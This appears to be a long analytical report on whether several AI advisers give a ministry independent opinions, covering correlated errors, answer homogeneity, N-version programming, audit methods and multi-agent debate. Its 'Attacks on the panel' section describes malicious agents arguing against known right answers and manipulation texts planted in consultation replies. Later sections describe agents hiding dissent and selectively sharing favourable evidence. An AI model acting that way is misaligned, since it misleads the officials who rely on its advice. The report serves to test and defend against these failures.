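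Differences in question difficulty can make two models' errors look linked even when the models err independently on questions of similar difficulty. Suppose that half of a test is easy and half is hard, and that two models each get 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones right, so both are right 70% of the time overall. If they err independently within each half, they are both wrong on 0.25% of the easy questions and about 30% of the hard ones, or about 15% of the whole test. A baseline that uses only their overall accuracy predicts 9%, which gives a φ of 0.30. A baseline that includes difficulty predicts 15%, which leaves no excess. If the two models were both wrong on only 25% of the hard questions, φ would still be positive, at about 0.17, even though they would share fewer errors than difficulty predicts.

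The excess correlations in the leaderboard data also shrank sharply once Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The models may be more alike than this finding suggests, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own results and treats a question as hard if many of them got it wrong. In the trapped panel, for example, all nine advisers fail on the same 15% of questions. A researcher who estimated difficulty from those nine would classify these questions as extremely hard and see no shared error left to explain, even though the advisers are very similar.

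Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation among OpenAI's models when they analysed them alone, although the models probably share designs and training data. The correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, because some of those models could answer questions that had looked impossible. The researchers also trained 40 versions of one standard prediction method to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000. These also looked independent until the researchers added other kinds of model. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent. A finding of "no excess" therefore means little unless you know which models and baseline were used.

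The results differ between the two leaderboards. The Hugging Face models fell into two groups that matched their makers and model families better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects, so there is some monoculture among them. The HELM models differed along only one dimension, which was close to overall accuracy. This could mean that they are independent or that they are all alike, and the data are not enough to tell which.

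### Hard for models or hard for people

Kohli got a very different result by measuring difficulty through human disagreement. A pair of sentences counted as harder the more its hundred annotators disagreed about it. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, which keeps the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between models. The average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06. In a separate calculation, difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall against independent voting, or 13.5% with ten levels of difficulty instead of three.

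The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Estimating difficulty from models' results attributes whatever all the models find hard to the question itself. Estimating it from people's results counts the same failures as shared error if people find the question easy. Suppose that five AI systems all misread a hospital table with merged cells that any clerk could read. The systems show no excess agreement if the table's difficulty is judged by models' results, but they share a serious weakness if it is judged by clerks' results. By contrast, a forecast of births in 2045 would be hard for both the systems and demographers.

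For a ministry, the human standard is usually more useful because it helps show whether a person would have caught the mistake. A clerk can correct the table, but a demographer may do little better than the systems at forecasting births in 2045. Difficulty estimated from a broad range of models is more helpful for deciding whether to buy a sixth system. If nearly every model on the market fails on a kind of question, a sixth will probably fail on it too.

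Human disagreement is still an imperfect measure of difficulty. People sometimes agree on a wrong answer, and they sometimes disagree because a question has no single right answer. For example, 55 out of 100 people might say that "A man is performing" follows from "A man stands on a stage with a guitar", while the other 45 say that it might or might not be true. If nine models all give the minority answer, all nine are marked wrong, though they share only a stricter reading of "follows".

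Such cases could affect the result greatly. Only 179 of the 1,000 pairs had at least 80% of the annotators in agreement, so on most of the test more than a fifth of annotators rejected the "correct" answer. Kohli acknowledges that the majority label on the most disputed pairs may be a preference rather than a truth. The models also shared a tendency to label pairs as contradictions. "Contradiction" was the correct label for about one pair in six, but it made up half of the wrong labels on the pairs that all nine models got wrong. The models may apply a looser definition of contradiction than the annotators did.

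Ambiguity is only part of the explanation. On the 179 clear pairs, the effective number rose only to 2.7. It was 2.0 on a different test, in which the models chose the better of two answers and the correct choice was fixed in advance. These models do share errors, but the figure of 2.2 depends partly on the choice of test. Policy questions tend to resemble the disputed pairs more than the clear ones. For example, the answer to "Does the evidence justify closing the unit?" depends on what one means by "justify", so five systems that all say yes may be applying the same threshold rather than making the same mistake.

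### Sameness when many answers are acceptable

A multiple-choice test supplies the options, so it cannot show whether a model would have left one out. To study homogenised advice, researchers need to ask models open-ended questions.

In the Artificial Hivemind study, Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models from 2024 and early 2025 the same 100 open-ended requests, based on what people had typed into a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the Qwen family once wrote the same motto word for word.

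The random pairs are a poor comparison, and Jiang and colleagues themselves describe them as only a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request resemble each other because they share a topic, a language and roughly a length. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored between 0.70 and 0.72. The lowest averages for different models are almost the same as these scores, so a figure of 0.75 does not show that two models had the same idea.

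Some of the original effect survives. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs scored above 0.8, the level it used as a sign of convergence, even under settings meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. But the 61% comes from answers by one model, so it is better evidence that a model repeats itself than that different models give similar answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the ideas directly. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% used a river. They dispute the original claim that the answers form two clusters, because they found one dominant idea and many rare ones, but their own count still shows little variety. The river is a very old human metaphor, and nobody knows whether people would use it less often than the models do. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison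 but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) counts identical answers instead of using similarity scores. Between July and October 2026, 105 models, with GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 among the newest, gave one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of all replies. "Oak" made up 95% of the replies for trees. When models were asked only to pick a word, 46% of the replies were "serendipity". Answers varied more in abstract categories, where honesty, the most common virtue, made up 23% of the replies for virtues.

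This study also compares the models with people. For 20 of the categories, psychologists had recorded the first example that came to people's minds, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18. Oak was the first tree for 31% of people. On average, the top answer accounted for 69% of the models' replies and 36% of people's. The tasks don't match exactly, because the people were listing as many examples as they could. They were also American undergraduates around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied even more.

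Models can give the same answer even when they avoid the obvious one. This is more worrying than all naming an oak, which does no harm, although one-word answers are a long way from policy advice. Mustard made up 91% of the replies among condiments other than ketchup. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and durian and rambutan together made up 78% of the replies. Similarly, Schaeffer and colleagues found that instructions to avoid clichés made the most common idea less common but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. A ministry that asks five systems for an unconventional alternative to closing its maternity units may well receive the same suggestion from all of them.

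The trend in longer answers is more hopeful. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave the models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, split the answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They measured variety as the number of different claims, all equally common, that would be just as varied as the answers. Variety rose over time in three of the four model families.

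Even so, every model's answers were less varied than the results of a web search. The top 40 Google results for a topic contained at least 18.7% more variety than the answers of GPT-5, the most varied model. Giving models web pages to draw on increased their variety considerably. Larger models were less varied than smaller ones, which is another reason a panel of the most powerful systems may not be the broadest. On country-specific topics, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language edition for five of eight countries.

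Variety of this kind includes false and irrelevant claims, so the search results may be broader without being better. The study also measures the range of claims each system produces, not how much two systems overlap. Five narrow systems could still cover a wide range together if each were narrow in a different way. Parikh's results suggest that systems are often narrow in similar ways, at least for short answers. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) likewise report in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often give only a small, standard selection of the many valid answers.

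### Where the sameness begins

How easily a developer could fix this depends on which stage of training causes it. A *base model* has not yet had the tuning described earlier, which begins with examples of instructions and good answers. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested two openly documented model series, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and found that answers were already very similar after the first stage of tuning. Most of their similarity scores were above 0.7, which is less impressive against the stricter baseline, but they also ran an experiment in which they counted ideas.

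Fortier and colleagues tuned the base version of Llama 3.1, a Meta model from 2024, on about 1,000 examples. A few showed the form of a metaphor, but none was about time, hope, doubt, language or nostalgia. The tuned model still favoured one comparison for each of four of these five subjects. The researchers then repeated the tuning with one added example that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not adopt the comparison, and 48% of its metaphors for time compared it to a river. When the added example instead used the comparison the model already favoured for a subject, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of the answers. The model took up the sandwich comparison only after the example was repeated five to seven times. The researchers conclude that tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from the original training text but does not easily create new ones.

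Parikh found a similar pattern in models whose developers had published versions from each training stage. In the largest, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, the share of replies that matched the most common answer across the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after the first stage of tuning and changed little afterwards. Yet the base models already favoured those answers. When Parikh compared about six popular answers in each category, the base models ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Tuning can evidently also introduce a new shared habit, since the OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts and the tuned version gave it 14% of the time.

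Tuning can also make answers less uniform. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, but V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 categories, while V3.2 did so in only seven. Much of the difference was extra randomness, which would give an official more varied answers but not a different analysis of the problem. If most of the sameness comes from text that all developers use, a ministry can't expect different companies' tuning to remove it. Giving the systems different documents looks more promising, given how much web pages widened the range of answers in the Copenhagen study.

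### From test questions to policy advice

The official in the maternity case consulted five systems. In Kohli's data, five of the nine models were worth about two independent advisers on average. Two is a reasonable first guess for a factual yes-or-no question and much safer than assuming five, but it could be too high or too low for a particular panel. The models in that study are also at least a year old, and the studies that include newer ones measured other things. Chen's 2026 results do show that models were still failing together in the middle of that year.

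Multiple-choice data are particularly weak evidence about joint failure in written advice, because a question that no model knows the answer to isn't counted as a joint failure if one of them guesses correctly. The data may also exaggerate how often models give the same wrong answer, since models choosing among only three wrong options will often pick the same one by chance. They also record only the final choice, not the reasons for it. Two systems might both recommend closure, one because of staffing and the other because of an outdated death rate, and the minister would want to know that their reasons differ. A briefing contains dozens of such claims, any of which the systems might share.

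None of these studies asked models for advice on a policy decision. A ministry could run a test closer to its own work by asking the systems about past decisions whose results it now knows. For example, it could ask them to estimate how many births moved to other hospitals after an earlier closure.

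## Tests that look for shared failures in a panel

Software engineers have looked for shared failures in separately built systems since the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Airbus put two separately written programs in a flap control system for its A310. Swedish railways did the same for signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if the two programs disagreed. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

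In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that condition in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 trial cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

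Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. The excess was 100 standard deviations, far more than chance could explain. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may lead everyone to make the same error. They did not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment exposed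 its ambiguities. If they were right, five AI developers could share mistakes even with no training text in common.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the student programmers had worked too casually, that the testing was inadequate and that their own experiments had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any of the critics' experiments with published failure rates, and that none of those experiments had tested independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part. It also found that failures were not independent. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but the NASA result strongly supports Knight and Leveson.

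The experiment was less damaging to N-version programming than the dispute can make it sound. A single program failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while a majority vote among three failed on only 0.004%, so voting was well worth doing. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about 0.0001% of cases. Anyone who had assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

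### The same experiment with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which write and run code largely on their own. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 trial cases. Of these, 27 made no mistake in a million further cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

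Most of these joint failures came from one mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which means finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. In 121 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases, and in 87 of those pairs the programs came from different coding agents.

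Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio 419 times, so voting was very effective against errors that only one program made. It did nothing when two of the three programs had the circle mistake. A ministry that consults several AI systems can expect much the same result, with good protection against an error peculiar to one system but poor protection against an error that many of them share.

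One specification is a narrow basis for general conclusions. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models and five programming languages. If program A fails F_A of T tests and program B fails F_B, independence predicts that both will fail on

expected joint failures = F_A × F_B / T.

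On ordinary tests, the actual overlap was on average about two standard deviations above this prediction, and the excess was statistically significant for 66% of pairs. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, the average rose to 3.4 standard deviations. Officials are most likely to want a second opinion on unusual cases, and in these tests second opinions were less independent on such cases.

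A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. The choice of models mattered more. The best pair, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 69%, but no combination did better than GPT-OSS alone.

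Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most were based on the same misunderstanding of the task. Different wrong answers can therefore have a common cause, and counting matching answers would not reveal it.

The twelve models were mostly small or already old, and some of the overlap reflects the difficulty of particular tests, which is also the issue behind the dispute over baselines. On the other hand, Nogueira and colleagues removed 824 problems that were too hard for the models. This was sensible for studying how failures differ, but it also removed many of the cases in which all the models fail together. An organisation auditing its own panel should keep such problems.

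### An audit of the panel

A ministry could adapt these methods to its own questions in six steps.

1. Write at least 100 questions that resemble the real ones and whose answers the ministry knows but the systems can't look up. Unpublished records of past closures would do. Ask for written answers, since multiple-choice options can hide joint failures. Decide beforehand what counts as wrong, for example an estimate more than 10% off.
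2. Put every question to every system in a fresh session, before any system or official sees another's answer. Save the answers with their reasons and sources, the model version and the date.
3. Put the same questions to several models outside the panel and to a few human experts. Jo and colleagues recommend varied models and varied questions, since similar models can look independent when studied alone. The experts show which of the panel's mistakes a person would have caught.
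4. Check the marking by hand. Chen discovered that an automatic marker had misjudged the accuracy of one wordy model by 26 percentage points, and had to mark every answer again.
5. For each pair of systems, compare the number of joint errors with the formula above and count how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Then calculate the common failure rate, β, with a confidence interval. Jo and colleagues advise choosing the baseline on principle, not by what fits the data, and checking whether the result survives under other reasonable baselines.
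6. Repeat the audit whenever a developer updates a model. Keep some questions in reserve, because a developer might train later models on questions that the ministry has already sent.

Several people should write the questions, including some who don't use AI systems for this work. Knight and Leveson cite a study in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. They suspect that people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs. An official who has read the reviews of small maternity units that the models draw on may never think to ask about the point on which those reviews are wrong.

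Suppose the ministry asks its five systems 100 questions, and the systems get 12, 14, 15, 18 and 20 of them wrong. The table compares the results with what independent errors would have produced.

| Systems wrong on a question | Questions in the audit | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 42 |
| One | 20 | 40 |
| Two | 6 | 15 |
| Three | 5 | 3 |
| Four | 3 | 0.3 |
| All five | 4 | 0.01 |

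The systems are right or wrong together too often. At least three are wrong on 12 questions, and the best system also gets 12 wrong, so a majority vote is no more accurate than that system. The two most accurate systems are both wrong on nine questions, although the formula predicts only 1.7 (12 × 14 / 100), so they may be a poor pair despite their accuracy.

On three of the four questions that all five systems get wrong, they give the same wrong answer. The official would therefore see 65 unanimous answers, 62 right and three wrong. This error rate of about 5% is the one to report to a minister who asks how reliable the panel's agreement is. If the human experts get those three questions right, the ministry should keep a person in the process.

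All of these rates depend on very few events. The usual interval for β, the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains every value reasonably consistent with the count. For four joint failures in 100 questions, it runs from the β at which four or more would occur 2.5% of the time to the β at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Joint failures | Questions | Observed β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
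| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0–3.6% |
| 2 | 50 | 4% | 0.5–13.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 4% | 1.1–9.9% |
| 8 | 200 | 4% | 1.7–7.7% |
| 20 | 500 | 4% | 2.5–6.1% |

With 100 questions, the ministry can't tell whether its systems all fail together once in 90 questions or once in ten. The interval for the unanimous answers is also wide, about 1% to 13%. Professional measurements have this problem too. In a panel of 15 models, Chen counted 16 joint failures on 480 mixed questions and six on 200 harder ones. The intervals, 1.9–5.4% and 1.1–6.4%, overlap too much to tell which set had the higher β.

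The width also affects repeat audits. If joint failures rise from four to seven after an update, the change could easily be due to chance. The official will learn more by reading the three new failures than by comparing the two percentages.

A rough interval can still be enough to decide on a purchase. Here, picking among the panel's answers can improve on the best system by at most about 11 percentage points (12% minus at least 1.1%). If that gain would not justify the cost, the ministry can stop there.

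### When there is no answer key

Nobody can mark answers about how much extra travel is fair as right or wrong, but the ministry can still check how wide a range of advice it gets. Two members of staff who don't know which system wrote which answer could list every option and reason the five systems raise, then compare the list with one from midwives, patients' groups and local councils. Suppose these groups raise 14 relevant options and the five systems together raise eight, six of which appear in every answer. The systems have then missed at least six options, and consulting all five has added at most two to what any one of them would have offered.

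Such a comparison has no agreed pass mark. Jo and colleagues note that it is unclear what baseline suits free text, so the ministry can judge its panel only against particular people and other models. It should also leave irrelevant suggestions out of the comparison, since a system could otherwise score well by adding nonsense.

The ministry can also test whether the wording of the question produced the agreement. An official could ask "Should we close units with fewer than 400 births a year?" and, in a separate session, "Should we keep units with fewer than 400 births a year open?" A consistent adviser will not answer yes to both, so if all five do, their agreement reflects the wording more than the evidence. The official could also put the cost figures after the safety figures, or describe the policy from the point of view of a family in a remote valley.

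Rewording a question can show whether the advisers in a panel change their recommendations together. If only one of five systems changes its recommendation, the official will see the disagreement. If all five change in the same direction, the panel is unanimous on each version of the question, which hides the fact that its recommendation depends on the wording. Each version needs several runs, because a single answer may change by chance. Consistent answers don't show that the advice is right, because a shared bias can survive any rewording.

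### Attacks on the panel

A false figure in a shared document can do the same damage whether it is an honest mistake or was planted by someone who wants the panel to fail. To test for this, the ministry could prepare a realistic report with one invented figure, such as a death rate twice the true one, and add it to the documents in a closed test. It would ask the same question with and without the report, and count how many systems adopt the figure and how many notice that it conflicts with the other documents. A leading question, such as "Since small units have twice the death rate, how quickly should we close them?", tests much the same weakness without a document. A good adviser would challenge the premise before discussing the timetable.

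A compromised panel member is harder to deal with, because its advice may look like useful dissent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) put malicious members into groups of ten AI agents, all running the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The groups answered questions with one right and one wrong option. In the market version, agents saw the current price of each option and bet play money on one. In the debate version, they read one another's arguments before giving a final answer. The researchers told the malicious agents to work out the right answer and then bet or argue against it.

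| Malicious agents out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

One agent alone was right 70.2% of the time, so the market was never accurate enough to justify consulting ten. Debate did better than the market when at least half of the agents were honest, but with nine malicious agents it was less accurate than a coin toss. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread faster than the other agents could correct them. DelibTrace, which the next section describes, examines how misinformation from one agent spreads through a discussion. A ministry's panel is most likely to resemble the first row, where debate performed well, though the margins of error on these figures are often around five points.

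In another version, malicious agents did not bet if the right answer already had a high price. Accuracy with eight malicious agents then rose to 77%. Begin and colleagues interpret this as the market deterring manipulation, but the rule kept attackers out when the market already favoured the right answer, and a determined attacker might bet anyway.

An official who picks the advisers whose errors are least correlated could select a malicious one. The errors of two honest agents had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten honest agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between an honest and a malicious agent was −0.33.

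The study also traces part of the correlation to post-training on people's preferences. In one model, Tülu 3, this step raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing models from different families lowered the correlation to about 0.40. These results all come from questions about common misconceptions, on which models may be unusually alike.

An attacker can influence a panel without controlling any of its members by writing text that they read. Ministries may use AI systems to summarise replies to a public consultation, and anyone can send a reply. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this risk with opinions from a British experiment in which small groups discussed public policy and a language model drafted a consensus statement. He compared ordinary sets of opinions with sets that included a text meant to manipulate the model,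 and checked whether the statement still followed the majority.

Standard models were widely vulnerable, most of all when opinion was almost evenly divided. That is also when a small distortion does the most harm, because it can reverse the apparent majority. Sober, instruction-like texts were especially effective. Attacks also succeeded more often when they pushed towards the positions of conservative unionist manifestos than towards those of the pro-independence left, so a model's own leanings may help some attackers.

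Gudiño-Rosero's defence combines a filter for suspicious texts, a structured record of each participant's position and additional training. It greatly reduced the failures, though he warns that better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks. He tested models individually, so the results don't show whether one text would mislead a whole panel. The ministry could test this by giving all its systems the same doctored set of replies in a closed test. It could also have a clerk count the positions in a sample of real replies, since text addressed to a machine can't influence the clerk's count.

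Propaganda on the public web could mislead several systems at once if they all retrieve it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests how often chatbots repeat false claims from the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the rate for ten leading chatbots at 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the rise to web access and fewer refusals to answer, both of which also made the chatbots more useful. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the test again in May 2026 but gives the results only in a report that readers must request.

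These averages are for individual chatbots and don't show how often all of them repeated the same claim, but they do set an upper limit. Euronews (2025) lists the August 2025 rates, which ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. All ten chatbots can't have failed together more often than Claude failed, so the rate of shared failure was between zero and 10%. NewsGuard could calculate the exact rate from the answers it already has, and the result would be more useful than another average to anyone who consults several chatbots.

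A more recent test gave better results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard researchers and the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but the AI summaries that appear above search results called for more caution, depending on the product. An official who checks a chatbot's answer with a quick web search may therefore be checking it against a weaker system. In its own audit, the ministry should test the exact products its staff use, with web search switched on, and record which pages each system cites to reveal any shared sources.

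### What a clean result leaves open

An audit can reveal frequent joint failures much more easily than it can show that they are rare. If the panel has no joint failures in 100 questions, the interval still allows a common failure rate of up to 3.6%. To bring the upper end below 0.1%, the ministry would need about 3,700 questions with no joint failures, and it doesn't have 3,700 past closures to ask about. Butler and Finelli at NASA argued similarly in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independent failure at the extreme reliability life-critical software needs.

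The interval also applies only to questions like those in the test. A panel that estimates travel times well may still fail together on the effects of a new staffing law, for which the ministry has no past cases. Adversarial tests are narrower still, because they cover only the attacks that the testers thought of, and a real attacker will look for ones they missed.

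## Experiments in which AI systems discuss a question

In an audit, each system answers alone. An official whose five AI systems disagree about the maternity units may want to let them read and reply to one another's answers. One system might then spot another's mistake or mention a fact that the rest lack. But the systems might also just settle on the most popular answer, and the official would then lose the useful warning that their disagreement gave.

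Researchers call the usual procedure *multi-agent debate*. Several agents, each a language model with its own instructions, answer a question separately. They then read one another's answers and answer again, usually for two or three rounds, and a vote decides the result. Du and colleagues proposed this in 2023 and reported that it improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that groups of agents often did better than single agents at arithmetic, software development and summarising text.

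A group of agents both produces several answers and discusses them, so comparing it with a single agent can't show which of these helps.

### Debate compared with a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. Groups of five copies of a small model answered seven sets of test questions, from arithmetic to medicine. In one condition, their answers went straight to a vote. In the others, the copies debated for two, three or five rounds before voting.

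Voting without debate was the most accurate method on average. With Qwen 2.5, a single agent was right 72% of the time, a vote without debate 77%, and the best form of debate 74%. With Llama 3.1, the figures were 62%, 72% and 70%. Most of the benefit that people had credited to debate therefore came from counting several answers.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They represent an agent's leaning towards each answer as a weight. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong one a weight of 2, so that it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers from agents just like itself and, for each one, adds 1 to the weight of that answer. On average three of the five are right, so the weights become 6 and 4, and the agent is still right 60% of the time. In any one discussion the agent may read four right answers, or only one, and shift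 accordingly, but these shifts average out, so its expected accuracy stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

Taking a majority vote on the five agents' first answers changes the chance of a correct answer, to 68% if the agents err independently. Discussion ends that independence, so a vote held afterwards can be less accurate than one held before, even if the agents' average accuracy hasn't changed.

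The proof assumes that agents count answers and don't weigh reasons. Discussion would help if sound arguments persuaded agents more often than unsound ones. To see how much, the researchers ran a version in which any agent that gave the right answer kept it from then on. Average accuracy rose above 80%, but this method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. A usable version, in which agents kept an answer that matched the majority, reached about 76%, roughly the same as the plain vote.

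The one mild exception came when the agents played a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer: debate scored about 84% on medical questions and the vote 82%. Every group consisted of copies of one small model, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether GPT and Claude would correct each other.

### A threshold for speaking up

Some later studies found that discussion helps and others that it doesn't. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, try to explain both results with one model. It covers a question with two possible answers and agents that behave in four ways:

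- *Withholding* is stating the majority answer in public while giving a different answer in private. An agent that disagrees with the majority does this with probability c.
- *Internalisation* follows withholding. With probability a, the agent adopts the majority answer in private too.
- *Reconsideration* happens when an agent states its own answer and sees others disagree. Its probability is ρ if everyone else disagrees, and proportionally less if fewer do.
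- *Correction* means that reconsideration ends in the right answer. Its probability is r.

In one example, ρ = 1, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, and only one agent in a large group is right. If that agent states its answer, it leads 0.8 others to the right answer on average. It also sees that everyone disagrees, reconsiders, and ends up wrong with probability 0.2, so speaking up adds a net 0.6 right agents on average. Mansuri and colleagues call this net correction rate γ, which equals ρ × (2r − 1). If the agent withholds its answer, it persuades nobody and switches to the wrong answer half the time, so the group loses 0.5 right agents on average.

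The right minority grows if (1 − c) × γ is larger than c × a. The two are equal at the critical withholding rate

c* = γ / (γ + a).

Here c* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 0.55. If agents withhold 30% of the time, the gains from speaking up (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42) exceed the losses from withholding (0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15), and even a small minority with the right answer can win the group over. If they withhold 80% of the time, the gains are 0.12 and the losses are 0.40, so a small minority disappears, although a large one may still win over the group.

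In this model, withholding does harm only by stopping a group from recovering from a wrong majority. If reconsideration leads to the right answer no more than half the time, the group can't recover even when nobody withholds anything. This may well happen on questions where the training text misled every system.

Openness does not help either if all the agents start out wrong, because none of them states the right answer and so none reconsiders. These are the common failures that β measures, and discussion reduces them only if someone introduces a fact that contradicts the agents' answers.

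### Hidden-profile tests on nine models

To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues used a *hidden profile*, a task psychologists invented to study human groups, in which the right answer can be found only by pooling facts spread across the members. Here, five copies of one AI model form a hiring panel that must choose the candidate with more positive findings. A shared briefing contains three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. An ordinary panellist also has private notes with one finding for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger. It therefore counts four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger, and picks the wrong one. If all five panellists pooled their notes, they would count 11 findings for the stronger candidate and 8 for the weaker.

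In some tasks, up to three panellists had enough private findings to work out the answer alone. The panellists first answered separately, then talked for three rounds. In each round, every panellist recommended a candidate and could reveal one private finding. A ministry that gives its five systems different documents creates much the same situation, because a vote on their separate answers cannot combine what they have read.

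The researchers ran 120 such tasks on nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, under three sets of instructions. In one, they told the agents to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed. In another, they gave no guidance on disagreement, and in the third they told the agents that the team valued agreement and would judge them on cohesion. Agents withheld least under the honesty instruction and most under the cohesion one. The further a panel's withholding rate was above its own threshold, the less the panel gained from discussion. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of tasks, one of them medical diagnosis, but was unclear on a third, where agents had to combine several documents.

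Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, withheld less than the others. Their thresholds were low because they internalised the majority answer so readily, so they still stayed above those thresholds under all three instructions. All six models the researchers tried gained more from discussion when the researchers switched reasoning off or, for Gemini, turned it down to the lowest setting.

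This isn't a good reason for the ministry to switch reasoning off in general. The hiring task requires only counting, and a model that counts well without reasoning may do badly on a harder question. The agents' disclosures may be more relevant to policy advice. Reasoning models tended to share the findings that supported their own recommendation and withhold those that went against it. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, more often shared the decisive facts and gained more from the discussion. An official could ask each system for the evidence against its recommendation as well as for it.

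### What a "private answer" measures

Because nobody can look up what a language model privately thinks, Mansuri and colleagues ask the agent the same question again in a separate request and tell it that no one else will see the reply. This request includes the same facts and earlier answers, but not the public statement the agent is about to make. The private and public answers are therefore texts that a model produces under different prompts. The researchers state explicitly that they don't take the private answer to be the model's belief.

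The results depend on how the models are asked for their answers. When models had to give their public and private answers in one reply, the private answer was less likely to have already moved to the majority, so more rounds counted as withholding and fewer as internalisation. Weaker models also changed their private answers when nobody disagreed and no new fact had appeared, so some of the movement is probably noise.

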